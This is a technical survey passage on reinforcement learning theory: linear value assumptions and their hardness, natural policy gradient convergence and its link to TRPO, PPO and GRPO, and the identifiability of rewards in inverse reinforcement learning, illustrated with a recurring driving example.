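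*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) studies a weaker assumption, linear Bellman completeness. The Bellman update, including its maximum over the next actions, must turn every linear function into a linear function, but its effect on nonlinear functions is unrestricted. Linear–quadratic control satisfies this condition. Fitted value iteration can diverge without it. In the two-state example of divergence, the feature is 1 in one state and 2 in the other, but the update gives both states the same value.

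A third assumption is that every policy's action values are linear. It suits policy iteration, which evaluates one policy at a time. The two-state example satisfies it because all rewards, and therefore all values, are zero, so linear values for all policies do not imply Bellman completeness. Bellman completeness does not imply this assumption either, since in linear–quadratic control a non-linear policy usually has a value that is not quadratic.

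Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, prefer the third assumption because adding features can never break it, whereas adding features can break Bellman completeness. Suppose a junction leads to two roads with equal rewards, and the features do not distinguish the roads or the two turns that lead to them. The Bellman update then keeps linear functions linear. If we add a feature that is 1 on the left road only, a linear function can value the left road at 1 and the right road at 0. The update then gives the two turns different values, which no linear function can do because their features are still the same.

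The weakest assumption is that only the optimal action values are linear.

| What is linear | Are polynomially many trials enough? | Where fast algorithms exist |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and transitions (linear MDP) | Yes | In general |
| Reward, and the update of any linear function | Yes | Deterministic transitions, or very few actions |
| Action values of every policy | Yes | Deterministic transitions, or a simulator that can restart |
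| Optimal action values only | Not always | Only under strong extra conditions |

### How a linear optimal value can hide an exponential search

In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Simon Du, Sham Kakade, Ruosong Wang and Lin Yang studied optimal values that are nearly linear. Their hard problem is a road that forks H times, with a reward at only one of its 2^H ends. The optimal value is 1 wherever the reward can still be reached and 0 elsewhere.

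Each road has a feature vector of length 1, and the inner product of any two of these vectors is between −δ and δ. Such vectors are almost perpendicular, and the number that fit into d dimensions grows exponentially with d. At each level of the tree, the weights are the feature vector of the one road that leads to the reward. The linear function then equals 1 on that road and is within δ of 0 on all the others. So the optimal value is linear up to an error of δ, but the features don't show where the reward is. With 30 forks, the driver has to search a billion ends.

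In 2021, Gellért Weisz, Philip Amortila and Csaba Szepesvári proved that a learner may need a number of trials exponential in the number of features d or the horizon H, whichever is smaller, even if the optimal value is exactly linear and the learner can restart a simulator in any state. The same year, Yuanhao Wang, Ruosong Wang and Sham Kakade published a related construction that is easy to check by hand.

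In terms of roads, each road i has a label vᵢ, a vector of length 1, and any two labels have an inner product between −1/4 and 1/4. One road, with label v*, is the hidden goal. A driver on road i who turns onto road j gets

```
p = vᵢ·vⱼ + ½          (always between ¼ and ¾)

j is the hidden road:   reward p, and the trip ends
any other j:            reward −½p, then the trip continues on road j with probability p
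                        and ends otherwise
```

From road i, the best choice is the hidden road, which is worth vᵢ·v* + ½. A driver who takes some other road j first and the hidden road next therefore expects

```
Q*(i,j) = −½p + p ( vⱼ·v* + ½ ) = p vⱼ·v*
```

This is exactly linear, with the known vector p vⱼ as the features and v* as the weights. The formula also covers the hidden road, since v*·v* = 1. Every other road is worth at most 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, and the hidden road is worth at least 1/4, so it is better by at least 1/16.

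However, the rewards along the way do not depend on v*. The driver learns about v* only by finding the hidden road among exponentially many, or by reaching the last junction, where the reward must be p vⱼ·v* because no steps follow. The trip continues with probability at most 3/4 at each step, so with 100 steps the driver reaches the last junction less than once in two trillion trips.

The example does not satisfy the stronger assumptions because its reward is not linear. A linear reward would need weights whose inner product with every label except the hidden one is −½, and such weights almost never exist when there are more than d randomly chosen labels.

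It also shows why extra conditions help. A driver who could return to any road already visited would retry each step until the trip continued, which would take at most four attempts on average. The driver could then easily reach the last junction and work out v* from d different rewards there. Ke and colleagues list the known algorithms for linear optimal values. One relies on this combination of restarts and a clear gap between the best action and the rest. Another needs the gap, deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state, and a third needs the whole system to be deterministic.

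### Fast algorithms under the middle assumptions

Under Bellman completeness, theorists know how to learn from polynomially many trials but not, in general, how to do the computation efficiently. The exploration bonus no longer works, because adding a curved bonus to a linear value function and then applying the update may produce a function the features cannot express. The alternative is to keep all value functions consistent with the data and act on the most optimistic one, which requires solving a hard non-convex problem every round. An algorithm from 2024 avoids this problem, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of actions.

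Mhammedi and colleagues solved the case of deterministic transitions, with random rewards and starting states. Their algorithm works one step at a time. For each step, it looks for at most d policies whose average features at that step can be combined, with small coefficients, to give the average features of any other policy. Data from these policies therefore cover every direction that matters. The algorithm uses the data to estimate the weights of the immediate reward before planning, because the weights of the long-run values can grow without limit even when the reward weights are small. The only outside routine it needs is one that finds the best action for given weights, which is trivial when there are few enough actions to list. The case of random transitions was still open in the July 2026 version of the paper.

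For problems where all policies have linear values, the first method that needed only polynomially many trials came in 2023, and it also relied on an intractable optimisation. Fast methods existed, but they had to restart a simulator from states they had already visited, because policy iteration changes the policy and old measurements of its value go out of date.

Ke and colleagues found a way to keep old data valid when transitions are deterministic. Their algorithm counts a state–action pair as covered if the data already determine its value accurately. In a state where every action is covered, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, and elsewhere it tries an uncovered action. After each trip, the algorithm finds the last uncovered pair and records the total reward from there to the end. After that pair, the agent visited only states where every action is covered. The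 algorithm no longer changes the policy in those states, so the recorded total stays correct. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total loss over T trips grows in proportion to d H³ √T, so the average loss per trip halves when T quadruples. Many standard test problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, come close to having deterministic transitions because most of their randomness is in the starting position.

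Assuming linear values for only some policies does not seem to be enough for computationally efficient learning. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) gives hardness results for that case, including one for a class of softmax policies.

### The natural gradient with a table

The simplest setting for the natural gradient has a separate parameter θ(s,a) for each state and action, with action probabilities proportional to exp θ(s,a). The update then adds a multiple of the action values to the parameters:

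```
new θ(s,a) = θ(s,a) + α Q(s,a)
new π(a|s) = π(a|s) exp( α Q(s,a) ) / Z(s)
```

Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Using advantages instead of action values gives the same policy, because the difference cancels in Z(s).

The driver with weights (1, 0.4) values routes A, B and C at 4, 1.6 and 4.2. Starting from equal probabilities, one update with α = 1 gives the routes probabilities of 43%, 4% and 53%, the same as the soft-optimal policy for these weights. After ten updates, C has a probability of 88%. B's probability falls to nearly zero in the first few updates, and the later ones shift probability from A to C more slowly because the two routes have similar values.

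Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved how fast this converges when the action values are exact and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their proof follows the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the optimal policy to the current one, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. Call this distance KLₜ after t updates, let η = (1−γ)α, and average log Zₜ over the same states:

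```
V* − Vₜ  =  ( KLₜ − KLₜ₊₁ + average of log Zₜ ) / η
```

Summing over T updates makes the KL terms cancel in pairs, leaving at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The log Zₜ terms measure improvement, and the total improvement cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), the largest possible value. Since no update makes the policy worse, the final policy is at least as good as the average one. The result is

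```
V* − V_T  ≤  log(number of actions) / (ηT)  +  1 / ((1−γ)² T)
```

With a large enough step, 2/((1−γ)²ε) updates are sufficient. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 updates, no matter how many states and actions there are.

For softmax policies, Agarwal and colleagues could prove only that the plain gradient converges eventually, and they conjectured that it can be exponentially slow. They obtained a polynomial bound by adding a penalty that keeps probabilities away from zero, but with 100 states and four actions, that bound is at least 5 quadrillion updates for the same accuracy. The bound is an upper limit, so real problems may need far fewer. They also proved that plain gradient methods inevitably depend on how well the starting distribution covers the states that the optimal policy visits. Kakade's experiment in which the agent got stuck in the worse of two states is an example.

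### Fitted values and the wrong states

A log-linear policy has only d parameters, so the update uses fitted values. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a variant that fits the action values by w·φ(s,a) on the states and actions the current policy visits, then adds a multiple of w to the parameters. The best policy found in T updates falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most

```
  B W/(1−γ) × √( 2 log|A| / T )            too few updates
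+ √( 4|A| κ ε_stat / (1−γ)³ )              too little data
+ √( 4|A| ε_bias ) / (1−γ)                 features that cannot express the values
```

|A| is the number of actions, and B and W limit the lengths of the feature vectors and the fitted weights. The first line shrinks with more computation. In the second, ε_stat is the extra squared error from fitting to a finite sample. The factor κ measures how poorly the starting distribution covers the feature directions that the comparison policy needs. A designer who knows only the features can always choose starting states and actions that keep κ at or below d.

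The third line does not shrink. Agarwal and colleagues call ε_bias the transfer error. The algorithm makes its fit in the states that its own policy visits, and the transfer error is the squared error of the best such fit in the states that the comparison policy visits. This error is zero in a linear MDP, where every policy's values are exactly linear.

The current policy and the best policy can visit very different states. Suppose the current driving policy spends one step in 1,000 on the motorway, and the fitted values are wrong by 1 there and exact elsewhere. The average squared error is then only 0.001. If the best policy spends half its time on the motorway, the transfer error is 0.5, or 500 times as much. A bound that uses the error on the current policy's own states has to multiply it by the largest such ratio, and by another 1/(1−γ).

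In *Linear Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Log-Linear Policies*, Yuan, Du and colleagues (2022) made convergence much faster by increasing the step size by a factor of at least 1/γ at each update. As the steps grow, the method behaves more and more like policy iteration. The shortfall, apart from a fixed floor, is at most

```
( 1 − 1/ϑ )^k × 2/(1−γ)        after k updates
```

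where ϑ is 1/(1−γ) times the largest ratio between the optimal policy's share of time in a state and that state's starting probability. With γ = 0.9 and a perfect match, ϑ is 10, and 73 updates reduce this term from 20 to below 0.01. If one state is 100 times as common under the optimal policy as at the start, ϑ is 1,000 and the same reduction takes about 7,600 updates.

The faster rate comes with a higher error floor, because the bound multiplies errors in the fit by an additional factor of ϑ√C + 1. Here C measures a second mismatch, between the states the algorithm visits and those the optimal policy visits. Yuan and colleagues attribute the higher floor to their method of proof.

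They also corrected a mistake in Agarwal and colleagues' sample count, which assumed that the random gradients in the regression are bounded. These gradients are unbounded because a trial can last arbitrarily long. The new analysis requires the starting distribution to cover every direction of the feature space. The number of samples then grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁶, so halving the error ε takes 4 times as many samples instead of 64.

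### Policy iteration with averaged values

Kakade had shown that an infinitely long natural-gradient step is a greedy step of policy iteration. In *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration*, Nanda and Chen (2026) proved that natural-gradient steps of every size correspond exactly to a smoothed form of policy iteration.

The argument is short. If the parameters start at zero, then after k updates they equal the sum of all past action values, each multiplied by its step size: θ = α₀Q₀ + … + αₖ₋₁Qₖ₋₁. The softmax policy for these parameters is the one that maximises the average of θ plus the entropy. Dividing both terms by the total step size S = α₀ + … + αₖ₋₁ does not change which policy is best, so the new policy maximises

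```
average over actions of Q̄(s,a)  +  (1/S) × entropy,       Q̄ = (α₀Q₀ + … + αₖ₋₁Qₖ₋₁) / S
```

This is policy iteration with two changes. The policy uses a weighted average of all past action values instead of only the latest ones, and an entropy bonus that shrinks as S grows makes its choice of actions less greedy.

On the map where B and C share a road at first, a driver with weights (1, 1) values A, B and C at 4, 4 and 6. With α = 1 and equal initial probabilities, the driver becomes more likely to choose C at the fork with each update, so the value of the shared road rises from 5 to 5.76 and then 5.96. After three updates, the policy at the first junction depends on the average of these values, 5.58, rather than the latest one. With an entropy bonus of weight 1/3, it takes the shared road 99% of the time.

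The correspondence lets Nanda and Chen use the standard proof for policy iteration. Applying a Bellman update to two sets of values shrinks the largest difference between them by a factor of γ, and the two kinds of smoothing do not destroy this property. With suitably growing steps, the loss in the worst state satisfies

```
largest V* − Vₖ  ≤  ( 1 − (1−γ)β )^(k−1) × ( γ × initial loss + 1 )
```

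where β is the weight on the latest action values in the average. No mismatch ratio appears, and the designer can fix the steps in advance. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1/2, 136 updates guarantee a loss below 0.01, compared with 66 for ordinary policy iteration. So the smoothing does not speed up the guarantee when values are exact. Its likely advantage is with fitted values, since one bad fit changes only part of the average.

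For log-linear policies, the bound gains a term 2e/(β(1−γ)²), where e is the largest error in the fitted values across all states, actions and updates. The three analyses can be compared at γ = 0.9, with three actions, unlimited data and updates, and an error of 0.01 in the fitted values. No policy can earn more than 10 in this setting.

| Analysis | Where the error of 0.01 applies | Guaranteed loss at most |
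|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Typical error in the comparison policy's states | 0.35, for the best policy found |
| Yuan and colleagues | The same | 3.8 with no mismatch, more otherwise |
| Nanda and Chen | Largest error anywhere | 4.0 |

Nanda and Chen say their result does not depend on the distribution of states, but for fitted values some of the dependence is moved into the error, e. The regression uses only the states the current policy visits, so the error can be large elsewhere. In the motorway example, e would be at least 1 and the bound would be 400, which is too large to be informative.

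The analyses so far also require the designer to handle exploration by supplying good starting states or exact values. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) combines the natural gradient with optimism, for objectives that include ordinary rewards as a special case. Its algorithm estimates the transitions, adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated action values, and takes a natural-gradient step on the result. In a linear MDP, it stores the vectors m(s′) only for next states it has observed and sets the rest to zero, because a full model could be enormous. When it reuses data from old policies, the number of trials it needs grows as 1/ε², apart from an error that depends on the class of policies.

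### When nothing is discounted

Most of these bounds contain 1/(1−γ), which becomes infinite at γ = 1. Lee and Ryu (2025) point out in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* that recent work on training language models uses γ = 1. The model writes a whole answer and gets one undiscounted reward at the end.

Without discounting, the value can jump when the policy changes slightly. Suppose the driver can wait in a lay-by forever with a reward of 0 at each step, or leave with a reward of −1. Always waiting has value 0, but a driver with any positive chance of leaving at each step will leave eventually, so the value is −1 however small the chance is.

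Lee and Ryu avoid such jumps by considering only policies that give every action a positive probability, as a softmax does. The states that the agent visits only finitely often on average are the same for all these policies, and only those states can contribute reward. The expected number of visits to them replaces the discounted visit frequencies in the policy gradient theorem. For non-negative rewards, the loss of the natural gradient then shrinks as 1/k, and the expected length of a trial under the optimal policy replaces 1/(1−γ). Increasing step sizes again give a geometric rate, but setting them requires knowing the mismatch ratio. The proofs cover policies with a separate parameter for every state and action, which language models don't have.

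### TRPO, PPO and group-relative methods

Nanda and Chen say that practical variants of the natural gradient, such as trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), dominate large-scale applications. John Schulman and colleagues introduced TRPO in 2015 and PPO in 2017. Both start from an equivalent form of the tabular update, in which the new policy maximises the step size times the action values, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy.

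TRPO replaces the penalty with a limit, maximising the expected advantage subject to an average divergence of at most, say, 0.01. For a small parameter change δ the divergence is about ½ δᵀFδ, where F is Kakade's Fisher matrix, so the best direction is the natural gradient and the limit determines the step length. For the driver who chooses A, B and C with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 and cares only about speed, the natural gradient is (1, 0) and the relevant entry of F is 2.25. Solving ½ × 2.25 × α² = 0.01 gives a step of α = 0.094, after which the true divergence is 0.0096. TRPO finds the direction by conjugate gradients, without storing F, and then shortens the step if the new policy's actual divergence exceeds the limit or the policy fails to improve. Kakade had suggested a line search for the same purpose.

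PPO drops the Fisher matrix altogether. For a model with a billion parameters, F would have 10 to the power 18 entries, and even TRPO's indirect calculations are expensive. PPO takes ordinary gradient steps on

```
average of  min( ρ × advantage,  clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage ),     ρ = new probability / old probability
```

The clip function replaces any value of ρ outside the range with the nearest endpoint. The driver therefore gains nothing from raising the probability of A above 0.30 or C above 0.60, or from lowering the probability of B below 0.20. PPO keeps Kakade's idea of measuring a step by how much it changes behaviour, but it does not follow the natural gradient. Its first step follows the plain gradient, (2.25, −1.75), which raises the probability of A, in relative terms, 31 times as fast as that of C. The natural gradient would raise it only 3 times as fast, matching the ratio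 of their advantages. Clipping removes the incentive to move a probability out of the range, but steps that improve the policy in other states can still push it out.

PPO normally trains a second network to estimate the state values from which it computes advantages. For language models, this network can be as large as the model itself. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the second network, and in 2025 it used GRPO for its reasoning model R1. The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

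If the driver makes a group of four trips, A, B, C and C, with rewards of 4, 0, 3 and 3, the average is 2.5. The differences from the average are 1.5, −2.5, 0.5 and 0.5. These equal the advantages in Kakade's example because the proportions of trips in the group happen to match the policy's probabilities. Dividing by the standard deviation, 1.5, gives 1, −1.67, 0.33 and 0.33. This division departs from the natural gradient. If all rewards were a hundred times smaller, GRPO would make the same update, while Kakade's would shrink a hundredfold. A question whose answers earn nearly equal rewards can therefore affect the model as much as one whose answers earn very different rewards.

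| Method | Direction of the step | Limit on the change in behaviour | Source of the advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakade (2001) | Natural gradient | Step size, or a line search | Linear fit on compatible features |
| TRPO | Natural gradient | Average divergence | Usually a fitted value function |
| PPO | Plain gradient of the clipped objective | Clipped probability ratios | Usually a value network |
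| GRPO | Plain gradient of the clipped objective | Clipped ratios, and a penalty for leaving a reference model | Average reward of a group of answers |

The convergence proofs for the natural gradient therefore do not apply directly to PPO or GRPO. TRPO is closer to the natural gradient, and Agarwal and colleagues note that the two make closely related updates when steps are small. But their bounds for both neural networks and log-linear policies still depend on how well the compatible features fit the advantages in states that the current policy may rarely visit.

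## How much of a reward behaviour can reveal

A soft-optimal agent's choices reveal only the advantages of its actions, which policy-gradient methods also estimate. The logarithm of an action's probability is its soft advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which combines the action's immediate reward with the value of the states it leads to. Knowing the whole policy is not enough to separate the two.

Suppose a driver reaches a junction where action a leads to road X and action b leads to road Y. Road X gives a reward of 2, everything else gives 0, and both roads end in a car park. With γ = 0.9, action a is worth 1.8 and action b is worth 0, so a soft-optimal driver chooses action a 86% of the time. If instead road X gives no reward and taking action a gives 1.8, the action values and the behaviour are the same as before.

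If roadworks swap the destinations, so that a leads to Y and b leads to X, a navigation system with the original reward switches to b. A system with the other reward still recommends a, which now leads to the road whose original reward is zero. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this danger to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that people's decision rules change with their circumstances. A forecaster therefore needs the reward people actually have, not just one that fits their past choices.

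### Potential-based shaping

Moving the payment from X to a is an example of potential-based shaping. Pick any number h(s) for each state and define a new reward:

```
r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)
```

In the example, h is 2 on X and 0 elsewhere, which adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to action a and subtracts 2 from X. Kang gives a short proof that shaping never changes a soft-optimal policy. Kang subtracts h(s) from every action value in state s, which lowers the state's soft value by h(s), and the new values satisfy the soft Bellman equation for r′. Every action value in a state falls by the same amount, so the action probabilities stay the same.

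The converse is just as short. If r and r′ have the same policy π, with soft values V and V′, then the log-probability of an action equals its advantage under both:

```
log π(a|s) = r(s,a)  + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)  − V(s)
           = r′(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V′(s′) − V′(s)
```

Rearranging gives the shaping formula with h = V − V′. So two rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy in a known environment exactly when they differ by a shaping term. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and Cao and colleagues proved it for agents with an entropy bonus. Both results assume the observer knows how noisy the choices are, because otherwise the scale of the reward is also unknown.

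The first line of the formula also shows that log π is a reward that fits perfectly, since shaping with h = V turns r into log π. At the junction this reward is −0.15 for a and −1.95 for b, and it is 0 everywhere else. Its soft value is zero in every state, so an agent with this reward that never looks ahead would behave exactly like the driver. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call such rewards myopic. A method that returned log π would pass any test of fit even though it had only copied the policy.

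A grid with 25 squares and four actions has 100 unknown rewards. The policy gives three independent probabilities per square, or 75 equations, which leaves 25 free numbers, one value of h for each square. A strictly optimal agent reveals much less, because the 75 equations become inequalities. A driver who always takes *a* shows only that *a* is at least as good as *b*, so the reward for X might be 2, 200 or, as in Ng and Russell's degenerate solution, 0. The driver who takes *a* 86% of the time shows that the gap between *a* and *b* is 1.8.

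Only some forms of shaping do harm. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved that a bonus of γh(s′) − h(s), based on the state the agent reaches, preserves optimal behaviour in every environment. If the driver gets 1.8 for arriving at X, by whichever turn, the roadworks cause no trouble. The bonus misleads the driver when it is averaged over the old destinations and attached to the action.

### Restricting the reward

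One remedy is to assume, as Ng and Russell did, that the reward depends only on the state. This rules out a reward for taking action a, so the only explanation left for the 86% is that the reward at X is 2 higher than at Y, and the system gives the right advice after the swap. It still could not advise on a new road from the junction straight to the car park, because none of the observed choices was between X and the car park.

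Two states are linked if some state has actions leading to both. Cao and colleagues show that in environments where each action has one possible outcome, behaviour determines a state-only reward, up to a constant, exactly when chains of links connect all the states. The junction links X and Y, but nothing links either to the car park.

Observers can partly test the assumption that reward depends only on the state. On the grid, 25 state rewards have to account for the 75 numbers that describe a policy, so most policies fit no state-only reward. But passing the test proves little in a small problem. The junction data, for example, fit both a state-only reward and one that depends on more than the state.

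Justin Fu and colleagues built this restriction into adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Their method learns a state-only reward g(s) and a separate potential h. It trains an agent on both until a classifier cannot distinguish the agent's transitions from the expert's. Kang shows that even perfect training recovers only log π, the log-probabilities of the expert's actions. Splitting log π into reward and potential works if the true reward depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic, and the states are well enough connected and covered by the data.

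Another way to restrict the reward is to require it to be linear in the features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the weights are unique exactly when no nonzero combination of the features is a pure shaping term in the states the agent can reach. The Fisher matrix has zero curvature along any pure shaping combination.

In a one-off choice among routes, shaping means adding the same amount to every route. With A = (4,0), B = (0,4) and C = (3,3), only weights of (0,0) on speed and safety do this, so only one set of weights fits the driver's behaviour. If the moderate route M = (2,2) replaces C, weights of (1,1) add 4 to every route. The observer can then learn the difference between the driver's two weights but not their common level. The observer cannot predict how often the driver would take C if it opened, because that depends on the common level.

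Unique weights can also be wrong. At the junction, an observer whose only feature marks road X finds the correct weight of 2. An observer whose only feature marks action a finds a weight of 1.8, which is also unique, and gives bad advice after the swap. An observer with both features learns only that 0.9 × (weight on X) + (weight on a) = 1.8.

### Anchor actions

Econometricians usually fix the potential by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state, called the anchor. In Rust's 1987 study of bus engines the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model. Kang sets out Magnac and Thesmar's argument for an anchor reward of zero. The anchor's action value is then γ times the average soft value of the next state, and it also equals V(s) + log π(anchor|s). Putting the two together gives

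```
V(s) = −log π(anchor|s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,anchor) V(s′)
```

This is an ordinary linear value equation with −log π as the reward, so it has one solution. Once V is known, the policy gives every action value, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves the reward.

The choice of anchor matters when the environment changes, although in a fixed environment it is, as Kang says, a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Suppose the observer takes b as the anchor at the junction. The roads offer only one action each, so those actions must be anchors too, with an assumed reward of 0. The equation then gives X and Y a value of 0 and the junction a value of 1.95, and the inferred reward for taking a is 1.8. Because this assigns the reward to a instead of X, the advice after the swap is wrong. An observer who knew that the reward on X is 2 and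 used that as the anchor reward would have recovered the true reward.

### Watching the agent in several environments

An observer who sees the driver both before and after the roadworks does not need such an assumption. Let x be how much greater the reward is for X than for Y, and u how much greater it is for taking a than for taking b. The choices before the swap give u + 0.9x = 1.8, and those after it give u − 0.9x = −1.8, so u = 0 and x = 2. Observing a second driver with the same reward but less patience would also work. With γ = 0.5, that driver takes a 73% of the time, which gives u + 0.5x = 1. Combined with the first equation, this gives the same answer.

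Cao and colleagues proved that two environments or two discount factors determine the reward up to a constant if they differ in the right way, but their condition is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restated it as a rank test. With N states, two environments have 2N unknown soft values, one for each state in each environment. Because the reward is the same in both, every state–action pair gives one linear equation in these unknowns. The reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2N − 1.

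Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the condition held for every pair. It also held for two versions of a 100-square grid, both when 20% of moves were random in one and 40% in the other, and when only the discount factor differed. For linear–quadratic control, Cao and colleagues found that two discount factors are always enough.

Environments that differ only slightly are of little practical use. If the two drivers' discount factors are 0.9 and 0.89, the observer finds x by dividing the difference between their log-odds by 0.01, so an error of 0.01 in that difference changes x by 1. Rolland and colleagues give a version of the test for estimated transitions, which the matrix must pass by a margin that grows with the estimation error.

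Observing an agent in more environments cannot fully reveal its reward if the state includes something the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. A driver may hate rain, but the same rain falls whichever road the driver takes, so the choice of road doesn't reveal the dislike. Route advice can ignore this dislike, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know whether the driver would pay to live in a drier city.

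Assuming that the reward is linear can make it recoverable when behaviour alone does not determine it. Rolland and colleagues modelled a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes at random. The model has 400 states, so recovering an unrestricted reward would need equations of rank 799, but two environments gave a rank of only 552. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. The equations for these three weights had full rank, and the method recovered the true values of 1, 1 and −1 exactly.

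A learner that can choose the environments needs very few of them. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person who is strictly optimal for the sum of a private reward, which depends only on the state, and a known task reward. In every state, the learner lets the person either stay for ever or move to a reference state with a reward of 0. If the person stays, the private and task rewards in that state add up to at least 0. The learner then adjusts each state's task reward and repeats, which carries out a binary search in all states at once. If private rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten tasks determine each of them to within 0.001. The known task reward also fixes the scale of the private reward, which strictly optimal behaviour would not otherwise reveal.

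A designer can rarely put people through tasks like these. Waiting for circumstances to change is more realistic, but people's preferences may change too, and all these results assume preferences stay the same.

### Rewards that rarely change

When the reward can vary over time, the potential can differ at every step, so behaviour leaves even more of the reward undetermined. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the reward that fits the policy and changes the fewest times. Their algorithm works backwards from the final step, extending each period for as long as some constant reward fits, and then starting a new one. They prove that this greedy method finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time.

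The junction shows how such a preference can help. Suppose every trip ends at a fixed time, and the driver sometimes reaches the junction at the last step, too late to get to X. A driver who wants X then has no reason to prefer a and takes each turn half the time. To explain this with a payment for taking a, the observer would have to assume that the payment stops at the last step. The original reward doesn't have to change over time, so the method prefers it. The method would be wrong about a driver whose payment really did stop at the last step.

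Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards that are weighted sums of a few unknown features, with weights that vary over time. Finding the smallest number of features means minimising the rank of a matrix, which is hard in general, so they use convex relaxations. Even if the reward is right, the features remain ambiguous. For example, replacing speed and safety with their sum and difference, and adjusting the weights to match, leaves every reward unchanged.

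### Predictions that survive

An incorrect reward can still produce some correct predictions. The table gives the probability that the driver takes *a* after various changes, as predicted by the original reward and by the reward given for taking *a*.

| Change | X pays 2 | Taking a pays 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 86% |
| A toll of 1 on X | 71% | 71% |
| The payment on X doubles | 97% | 86% |
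| The driver's γ falls to 0.5 | 73% | 86% |
| The destinations swap | 14% | 86% |

The toll forecast is right because the two rewards still differ only by a shaping term after the same known amount is added to both. Even with log π as the reward, the forecast would be correct. But to predict the effect of doubling the payment, the observer has to know where the payment is.

Rolland and colleagues found that every reward that fits the observed agents gives an optimal policy in a new environment if and only if the observer would learn nothing more about the reward by watching an agent there. They tested this on a grid of 400 states in which a random wind pushes the agent. The wind made the reward impossible to identify, and after four experts with different winds, further experts added no information. The inferred reward was still wrong, but it produced the right policy for other wind distributions.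 In the investment model, observing agents at productivity volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 was enough to predict behaviour at 0.6.

Amin and colleagues give a guarantee for tasks that arrive in any order, even an adversarial one. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal loses more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible weights and plans with its centre, and each mistake lets it discard the half on the wrong side. For a linear reward with d features, suitably scaled, it makes at most

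```
2d(d+1) × log( 4√d / ε )
```

mistakes, regardless of the number of states. With two features and ε = 0.1 the limit is 48. An adversary can stop the learner from ever identifying the weights by repeating the same task, but the learner then has nothing left to get wrong.

### When the observer is wrong about how the agent chooses

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

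Any reward then fits any policy, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. Three explanations are especially simple:

- a reward of zero, with a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward;
- a reward of 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for the others, with a planner that maximises immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that minimises immediate reward.

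More generally, reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the policy unchanged. The driver who usually takes a may like X and choose well, or hate X and choose badly. Both explanations still fit when the driver usually takes b after the roadworks, so the extra environment that separated x from u cannot tell these two explanations apart. Whatever policy a machine follows on the person's behalf, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward.

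The usual response to such results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program can also produce the policy with a few extra instructions, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The three explanations above need only a few more instructions than the policy, so they are close to the minimum length. A realistic account of someone's biases and values contains more information than the policy, so it should be longer. The reversed version of that account is about as long as the original.

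The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language that makes the realistic account very short. Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that the result holds for reasonable languages, a term with no agreed definition. Observing the person in many environments would not make simplicity a reliable guide to the reward either. A table of everything the person would do in all of them is enormous, and its shortest description may well contain a realistic planner and reward, but a few more instructions can label that whole program "planner" and set the reward to zero.

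Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions, which no observation of behaviour can supply. People seem to share some of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Each practical response adds such an assumption. Owain Evans and colleagues allow for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer them together with the preferences. Others assume that the planner is close to noisily rational, or train a model of the planner on examples. Known rewards, like the task rewards of Amin and colleagues, can also reveal a perverse driver, who would take action a less often after a bonus for taking it, provided the same planner handles bonuses and private preferences.

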